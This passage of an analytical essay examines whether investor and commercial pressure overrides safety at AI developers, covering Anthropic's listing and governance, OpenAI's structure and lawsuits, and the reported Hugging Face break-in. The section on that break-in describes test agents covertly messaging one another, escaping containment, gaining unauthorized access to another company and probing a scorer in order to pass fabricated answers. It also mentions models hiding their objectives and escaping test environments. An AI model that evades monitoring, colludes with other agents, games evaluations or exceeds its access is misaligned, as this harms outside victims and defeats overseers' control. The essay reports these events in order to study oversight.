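Fast growth also makes delay more expensive. By the figures Mowshowitz cites, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter. Suppose it kept growing at that rate and a six-week delay pushed the whole growth path back by six weeks. Revenue in each later quarter would then be about 16% lower than without the delay. For a company growing 5% a quarter, the loss would be only about 2%. (Both figures overstate the cost if existing models keep winning customers during the delay.)

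Several of Anthropic's new shareholders also stand to gain from its growth as suppliers. Five of the seven private buyers already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares, supplies equipment to Anthropic and has offered to lend it money to pay the rent on that equipment. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic and also runs a rival developer, Google DeepMind. It owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, and its offer of $10 billion in conditional financing was still open.

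These companies hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. Their contracts give them more specific rights, such as deciding when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A supplier might not need to, because Anthropic knows which milestones it must meet to receive the next payment.

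### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes its business and main risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's S-1 describes the company's technology as posing "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

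Anthropic also warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so if a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most 15% of the loss. This gives them a financial reason to accept more risk than the public would, unless they also own shares in the many other companies that such a disaster would hurt.

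Anthropic also warned investors that caution might slow its progress and reduce its revenue. Mowshowitz, in a close reading of the S-1, puts such passages under headings such as "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits" and "We're Too Safety". These warnings have a legal use as well as an ethical one, since a shareholder who loses money in a delay can't easily argue that the company hid the possibility. Mowshowitz still thinks the document plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wanted to seem as normal as possible to investors.

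The most substantial sacrifice Anthropic has disclosed is its decision to delay training its next model by more than a month. It made that decision in the same autumn it was preparing to sell shares, when managers who cared only about the offer price would have wanted good news. The delay is therefore decent evidence that investors did not dictate the training schedule. It is weaker evidence about their influence on releases, because the delay came at the start of training and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models.

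Listing also benefited outsiders. Securities law penalises a company for misleading investors, and Anthropic declared in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for automated research, which a private company could have kept quiet for longer.

### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

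Directors of an ordinary corporation can also delay a dangerous product. They can argue that a disaster would ruin the company, and American courts rarely second-guess business decisions made carefully and without a conflict of interest. But the directors are supposed to justify the delay by its eventual benefit to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can accept a permanent loss to shareholders, for instance by delaying a product to remove a feature that would help terrorists more than it would hurt the company.

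Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but only weakly obliges them to balance the two. Directors meet that duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that at least one sensible person would approve. A board that read a careful risk assessment would almost certainly meet this standard whether it then released the model or waited.

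Few people can enforce even this duty to balance interests. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over it only if together they own at least 2% of the company. In a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million are enough if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price on November 20, that would have been about 22,500 shares. Members of the public can sue for damages if a model injures them, but they can't go to court beforehand to make the directors balance more carefully, even though the company is supposed to take their interests into account. In Britain, inspectors can enforce the 1974 Act's duty to the public before anyone gets hurt.

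Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's corporate form gives the board legal latitude to consider wider harms, for example when deciding whether to deploy a system, but does not make directors directly accountable for doing so. Anthropic therefore added a trust to its structure.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and three of five later, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust now elects and can remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three through a single special share that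 carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

Investors who bought ordinary shares in November hold part of the remaining 49.9%. Anthropic told them that they would generally be unable to affect any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". The listing weakened investors' formal position because they lost the one board seat that preferred shareholders had filled on their own.

The trust cannot directly forbid a release. Under the S-1, it has no authority over daily management and strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, nevertheless describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Both descriptions can be true if the trust works through the directors it chooses. It receives advance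 notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives it time to act.

Suppose Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous. The trustees could urge their four directors to vote against it, and those four could outvote the other three. If the four refused, the trustees could replace them, but the process might take weeks, and the model might already be out. It is also unclear whether such a decision has to go to the board. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, found no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on releases. Anthropic's safety policy requires the board and the trust to approve some Risk Reports, but Anthropic can amend that policy.

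Suppose the trust's four directors blocked a release that the founders wanted. The founders' 50.1% would not help, because it does not count in electing them. But Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain limited matters and no claim on profits. If Mowshowitz is right, most of the people who could overrule the trust own shares in the company. Many of them joined it because they worry about AI, so they might well side with the trustees, but the trust would still be less independent than one would expect from its four seats.

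Vacancies can also weaken the trust's control of the board. The trust was supposed to have a majority, but in early October it had filled only three of its four seats. This left the board split three to three, and the chief executive had the right to break a tie.

The existing trustees appoint new ones, for renewable one-year terms, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, which Nasdaq's rules permit because the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the usual independence requirement (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). The notice gives management a chance to object early, but not to veto an appointment. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate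 governance, not AI safety. The agreement governing the trust was not public in early October, so outsiders could not check what else might limit it.

The founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that impatient shareholders could not use one annual meeting to replace all the directors they can elect. The trust's share has no expiry date.

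### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also run its commercial business through a public benefit corporation since a reorganisation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the corporation after the change, but has the right to appoint and remove every director. Anthropic's trust chooses only four of that company's seven directors and has no economic stake.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power than anyone on Anthropic's trust. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, it can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI's terms with the state attorneys general also require directors of the business to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors must instead balance profit against other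 goals. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity, which is broad enough that a director could argue an earlier release would serve it.

The two boards may be less separate in practice than on paper, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and the foundation's stake grows when the business does. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the arrangement is stronger than earlier proposals but says "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this by limiting the roles of two directors. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's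 board but has no vote there.

OpenAI's history also shows that legal powers may not give a board control in practice. In November 2023 a non-profit board with full legal control of the company dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest backer, and the board gave way within days, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, whereas an independent review attributed it to a breakdown of trust. On either account, the board had the power to dismiss Altman but could not sustain the decision, because the staff and a large investor could together have left the company with almost no employees. Staff loyalty to Altman probably mattered too, so investor pressure alone does not explain the outcome.

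Google DeepMind has no comparable structure. It is part of Alphabet, a listed company that also owns Google's search and advertising business. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors may delay a model but should believe the delay serves the company and its shareholders in the long run. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal form, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

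Alphabet has two features that reduce investor pressure. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long controlled most of the votes through shares that carry extra votes, and advertising profits can pay for AI research without a new funding round. DeepMind has to satisfy Alphabet instead. If Alphabet's managers think a rival's chatbot threatens search, they can hurry DeepMind even without pressure from outside shareholders.

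| | What directors may do | What they must do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delay a model even if shareholders never get the money back | Balance shareholders' interests, affected people and the public purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake; the trust, by replacing directors |
| OpenAI | The same | Balance the same kinds of interest in general, but consider only the mission on safety and security | Shareholders with a large enough stake; the foundation, by replacing directors; state attorneys general |
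| Alphabet, for Google DeepMind | Delay a model if they think it serves the company in the long run | Act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders | Shareholders, though courts usually defer to directors |

### Whether founder control protects caution

Critics can fairly object that almost all the provisions in these structures permit caution rather than require it. Directors at Anthropic and Alphabet may vote to wait, but a director who never does will probably break no law. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on the founders is the same kind of gamble. A legal duty to achieve a particular level of safety would reduce a company's reliance on character.

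The defence is that letting leaders be cautious is valuable when shareholders would otherwise punish them for it. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders' votes were meant to insulate Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders. A chief executive who can't be outvoted can spend six weeks on security without worrying about a shareholder revolt.

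There is also some evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money on principle. Before the listing, they refused to let the US government use Claude for any lawful purpose, because that could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court when it filed to list, and told investors that it might lose other customers because of the dispute. The refusal was about who may use a model and for what, so it doesn't show how the company would decide when to release one.

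Special voting shares can protect founders from shareholder pressure whether the founders are careful or reckless. These shares are common in the technology industry. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Presumably not all 15 were unusually careful. Founders can also use the shares to block investors who want more caution. If a pension fund feared for the rest of its portfolio and proposed that Anthropic wait 90 days before using each new model, the founders could vote the proposal down on their own.

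Only the trust can restrain the founders without their consent, but making it more independent would also make it less accountable. Fortune compares OpenAI's old board with the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose political stand led several American states to sell almost $1 billion of pension fund investments in its parent, Unilever. A critic of that arrangement told Fortune that the directors could do whatever they wanted, however much damage it did, and that nobody could easily remove them. Trustees who could block a release against the wishes of founders, staff and shareholders would have similar freedom. That freedom may be justified for decisions that might kill people who own no shares. But independent trustees can also be wrong, and unlike a public regulator, they don't answer to an elected government.

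### Telling investor pressure from managers' ambition

Managers may hurry a release because they want to beat their rivals, though outsiders tend to blame investors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to speed up AI research, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A founder could want to follow that plan without any pressure from investors.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It had no public shareholders until nine months later, so their votes and a falling share price can't have caused the change. Private investors might still have influenced it. Anthropic raised $65 billion from them in May, and a company preparing to ask for that much money may not want to be bound by a promise to pause. The order of events fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with Anthropic's own account that the old policy had become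 unworkable.

Comparing testing time with the financial calendar would give better evidence. If testers consistently got less time in the weeks before a funding round or a quarterly report, investors would be the likelier cause. Changes in testing time after the listing could also be compared with changes at a developer that did not list. Suppose, using invented figures, that outside testers' time with each model fell from 10 days to 6 at Anthropic after November 2026, and from 9 to 8 at the other developer. One of Anthropic's four lost days would reflect whatever affected both companies, such as fiercer competition, and the other three might be due to the listing. A few releases would not be enough to tell, since each model differs and companies change their testing methods.

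Google DeepMind does not have to raise money from outside investors. If it shortened tests as much as companies that do, the need for capital could hardly be the main reason companies shorten them. Competition for customers, or the ambition of the people in charge, would explain more.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether an early release came from investor pressure or managers' ambition. An email from an investor asking for an earlier release date would show pressure, while a board paper in which managers propose the date before any investor has heard of the model would show ambition. Spending commitments are harder to classify, because a manager who releases a model early to pay for computing power is under real financial pressure, but managers also chose to sign the contracts. The forecasts they relied on when they signed would help settle this. If those forecasts assumed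 a new model every few months and made no allowance for a failed safety test, the pressure began with the managers' own plan.

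## Whether commercial pressure has overridden safety at AI companies

The override test has four parts: a known hazard, an available safeguard, a decision to omit or relax it, and time or cost as the reason. For Piper Alpha, the question of whether time or cost was the reason remained partly open even after a public inquiry. The evidence about AI companies is thinner and comes mostly from the companies themselves, evaluators they invited, journalists, and undecided lawsuits.

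### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent tries to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop customers from using them for dangerous hacking. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages in a shared internal system, reached the internet, and used exposed login details to break into Hugging Face.

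*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. The agents' test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to fabricate answers but expected the automatic scorer to catch them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

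KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face announced the incident on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, a week after the attack, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21.

### What OpenAI knew and what it could have done

OpenAI had warnings from late May, when, by its account, an internal team noticed that agents were using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared system, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system down and closed the holes it had found.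 It restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

Some people at OpenAI therefore knew before the restart that agents could get around the controls. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, the restart would fit Turner's theory of disasters, as the restart of Piper Alpha's pump did.

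But according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had warned top executives more generally, months earlier, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. If that is accurate, top executives knew about the hazard, as did people below them. Nobody seems to have predicted an attack on another company, but executives did not need to predict one to see that poor monitoring was dangerous.

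OpenAI had a good reason to leave out one safeguard, the customer filters, because they would have blocked the hacking that the test was meant to measure. Piper Alpha's crew made a similar trade-off when they switched the fire pumps to manual to protect divers. Both decisions made the remaining protections more important.

OpenAI could have monitored the test without spoiling it. It already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used the models for coding. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a considerable admission, although OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the attack, and the earlier version might have missed more.

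Clearer instructions might also have helped. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the setup and standing instructions it uses for customers could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test, a result it did not have in July.

The simplest safeguard was to stop the test. OpenAI could have ended it on June 27, or waited after July 5 until it understood what the agents had been doing. It did neither, so at least its decision to continue meets the first three parts of the override test.

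### Why OpenAI carried on

The best evidence of motive is the executives' reported answer to the two employees, which was that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. The employees told The New York Times that the company added no security measures afterwards. The newspaper had seen messages in which they raised their concern, which makes their account stronger than an anonymous recollection. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, treats it as proof that a greedy company caused the chaos.

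However, the exchange took place months before the attack, and nothing published so far connects it to the decisions of June 27 and July 7. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which did go on sale, played a smaller part. A release deadline can explain the decision to continue only if stopping the test would have delayed a release. Otherwise, OpenAI had little to lose by stopping, and misjudgement is the likelier explanation, as it was for the ferry company that refused to fit warning lights.

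OpenAI does not mention time or cost as a reason. It says its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on what it understood about the threat at the time, and it attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for gaining unauthorized access. These technical causes are plausible, but a company that expects lawsuits has little reason to disclose that it was rushing.

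The outside investigation could not settle whether commercial pressure had overridden safety, because it examined the agents rather than the managers. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact most non-public information. OpenAI's response and its earlier incidents in training were outside their remit. As a result, the public knows far more about why the agents attacked Hugging Face than about why people let the test run. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledged that they did not want to deter other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

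### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, misled the public about its safeguards and kept testing despite evidence that it could not contain its models.

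Bonta makes these allegations on "information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. The dates in OpenAI's own report support much of his account of missed warnings. His claim about culture is harder to prove, because a company can generally favour speed and still make a particular mistake for some other reason. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If so, the state may not yet have the documents that would show a motive, but it can now ask a court to order OpenAI to produce them.

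OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Other developers have had similar incidents, which could mean that agents are hard for anyone to contain or that all the companies are hurrying.

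OpenAI accepted delays once it understood the danger. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and in August it was holding back its next major model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It had also paused a different unreleased model after that model escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, an incident Axios mentioned in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). These delays are evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put speed first, but weaker evidence about whether it will stop for an ambiguous alert.

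In an earlier dispute, reported by Fortune (2026) in February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for hacking, but replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. If the Midas Project is right, public documents are enough to show that OpenAI omitted a safeguard it had told the public it would use. But a disagreement over what a rule means is not evidence that a deadline caused the omission.

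### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic estimated in its August Risk Report that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two, the threshold for stricter precautions. METR concluded in November that the report had understated the acceleration. With access to internal data, METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

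Commercial pressure could explain the low estimate, which postponed some expensive precautions while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But investors might have welcomed news that Anthropic's research was speeding up, so they may not have wanted a lower estimate.

An honest error is at least as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely.

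Anthropic may also have been reluctant to announce a dramatic acceleration before it was sure, or worried that the news would spur its rivals. That would be caution about making claims, not about danger. If a threshold is meant to trigger precautions, it is safer to declare it crossed too early than too late.

There is only one estimate to judge by so far, and a longer record would help to tell these explanations apart. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth. If each was equally likely to be high or low, the chance of four in a row being too low would be 1 in 16.

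Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't tell whether anyone at the company proposed a higher figure in August, or what the company then expected of the models it was training. But METR agreed that the mid-July models were low-risk, so the low estimate probably did not result in a dangerous model being used.

| Part of the test | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's August estimate |
|---|---|---|
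| Known hazard | Met: staff had seen agents get around the controls | Partly met: the company knew it was close to the threshold |
| Available safeguard | Met: it could have stopped the test | Met: it had already listed the precautions |
| Safeguard omitted | Met: it restarted without fully understanding the problem | Unknown: it had begun some precautions early |
| Time or cost as the reason | Unproven, with some evidence from staff | Unknown |

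### What staff can and cannot show

Jan Leike is the person best known for resigning over this issue. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he criticized its priorities and said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He knew first-hand what his team had received, but he also joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks. His complaint concerned research for the future, and he did not identify a known danger in a product OpenAI was selling.

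Two later departures followed a similar pattern. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left and called the race to build human-level AI a very risky gamble. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. These statements show that pressure worried well-placed people at both companies, but neither man named a safeguard that managers had dropped to save time. The messages reported in September 2026 are stronger evidence than all three resignations on whether commercial pressure overrode safety, because they record a specific concern and the reason executives reportedly gave in reply.

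Insiders have access to test results, release dates and internal arguments that outsiders don't. But each insider sees only part of the company. A researcher who is refused computing power may not know what another safety team received, or why an executive thought the existing monitoring was adequate.

It is also hard to tell how widely colleagues share a critic's view. If 100 people at a company of 5,000 think it neglects safety (invented figures), a newspaper could easily find eight of them, even though 98% of the staff disagree. But silence doesn't prove that staff are content. Many hold shares in their employer, and until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped this requirement after it became public.

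*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a newspaper's investigation, cites Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security, who thought OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure. Security companies benefit when people worry about security flaws, but independent researchers had also found flaws that exposed staff messages and users' chat logs, and said OpenAI did not take their reports seriously at first. OpenAI replied that it takes every report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and had slowed some of its AI development.

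According to the same summary, staff said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, make most everyday security decisions. Their messages from late June and early July would be much better evidence than further testimony about the company's culture.

### Who gets hurt

British critics of self-regulation wrote mainly about workers, but the people AI agents have harmed so far are mostly outsiders, who did not know a test was going on. Four nonprofit groups that sued five AI companies in November list several examples in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

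This makes the case for self-regulation weaker than in factories. A press operator knows the machine, can complain to a foreman and may have a union. The Robens committee could at least argue that employers and workers shared an interest and could discuss it. The library and the police department had no such relationship with the companies whose agents affected them.

Developers suffer some of the harm their agents cause. Axios reports that on July 19 OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. A company therefore has selfish reasons to contain its agents, though those reasons don't reflect all the harm to others.

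### Whether anyone can count the deaths

Both sides of the British argument relied on deaths, which officials could count and divide by the number of workers. There is no comparable figure for AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, citing among other things a 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which a student killed two people and wounded six. The student had exchanged more than 270 messages with ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs blames the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". In reply, OpenAI mentioned its protections for minors, such as age prediction and parental controls, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

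The cause is plain when an unguarded machine takes off a hand, but it is harder for a court to decide whether a killer would have acted without a chatbot. The total number of suicides among chatbot users doesn't show whether chatbots contributed to them. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so one would expect around 90,000 suicides a year among a billion users even if chatbots had no effect. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots.

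Escapes by AI agents are easier to count and may serve as an early warning, much as oil and gas leaks do offshore. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Even the higher figure is hard to interpret, because companies that monitor their agents more closely will find more escapes, and those that run more agents will have more. A fair comparison would need one definition of an escape for all developers and a rate per hour of agents' work.

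### Whether inspectors can stop the work

No American official had the power to stop OpenAI's test on the spot, as a British safety inspector can with dangerous work. Bonta sued 18 weeks after the attack ended. California's AI safety law is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so he relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

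Under those laws, the state can seek $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If the court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state also wants court-ordered changes and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter far more.

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that these would examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. To find out whether commercial pressure had overridden safety, investigators would also need to read managers' messages about schedules and budgets, which a company is unlikely to hand over voluntarily.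 METR's staff were there by invitation and lacked the authority that a public inquiry gave Lord Cullen.

Powers alone are not enough. The Department of Energy inspected Piper Alpha and learned very little about whether it was safe. An AI inspectorate would need staff who could understand a complicated test environment, and it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

### Whether staff can refuse or report safely

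Contract workers in the North Sea feared that a complaint would get them marked "not required back". AI researchers are in a stronger position because they are scarce and often wealthy. California also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously within the company.

OpenAI dismissed safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The timing does not prove retaliation, but the dismissals may make colleagues more reluctant to speak up even if they had other causes.

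OpenAI has made it easier for staff to stop a test. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity. In June the on-call staff had let the test continue while its significance was unclear. The managers of the platforms that kept feeding oil to Piper Alpha had also continued by default. The new rule makes pausing the default, which is a real improvement, though OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it.

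### Whether the government wants speed

Carson argued that the British state held back safety because it needed oil revenue. The US government also wants things from AI companies, and in 2026 it punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to the Pentagon's use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, and said the agreement contained similar limits.

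When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it kept a safeguard against a hazard it had recognized, despite serious consequences for the company, so commercial pressure did not override safety. The dispute also differed from Carson's case because the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, not an earlier release. In both cases, though, the government depended on an industry's product and had its own reasons to resist limits on it. Other developers could see the consequences of Anthropic's refusal. The government's defenders make a serious argument that elected officials, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful technology.

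American government is also more divided on AI than Britain's was on oil. The British department that wanted North Sea oil production also inspected safety. State attorneys general in the United States have no production targets, and Boone notes that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed its suit. Attorneys general usually act after the harm, but because they are independent, Carson's theory fits the United States less well.

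### Scholars for and against the comparison

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, compares the warnings at OpenAI with the Ford Pinto scandal. In the 1970s, Ford sold the Pinto with a fuel tank that could catch fire in rear-end collisions. A company memo that weighed the cost of safer fuel systems against the value of lives lost in fires became famous as proof that Ford had put money first. But Ford wrote the memo for regulators, about a proposed rule on rollovers, not to decide the design of the Pinto's tank. The executives' reply at OpenAI could likewise turn out to concern a different decision from the ones that led to the attack, a parallel Marcus may not have intended.

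In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe races that erode safety as an old problem that governments can address by regulating sector by sector. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute also judge AI by the standards of older industries, but in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) they object to how AI developers use the language of safety engineering. They argue that developers have replaced the field's established methods with vaguer ones and accept more risk than nuclear or defence engineers would.

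Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, rejects the industrial model of learning from accidents. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people must align a dangerously capable AI correctly on the first critical try, because a failure could kill everyone. Britain rewrote its offshore safety law after Piper Alpha, but nobody would be left to hold an inquiry into a disaster with no survivors. The Hugging Face attack was a more ordinary accident, since the victim stopped it and OpenAI changed its procedures afterwards. Whether later failures also leave time for corrections depends on how capable the models are when they happen.
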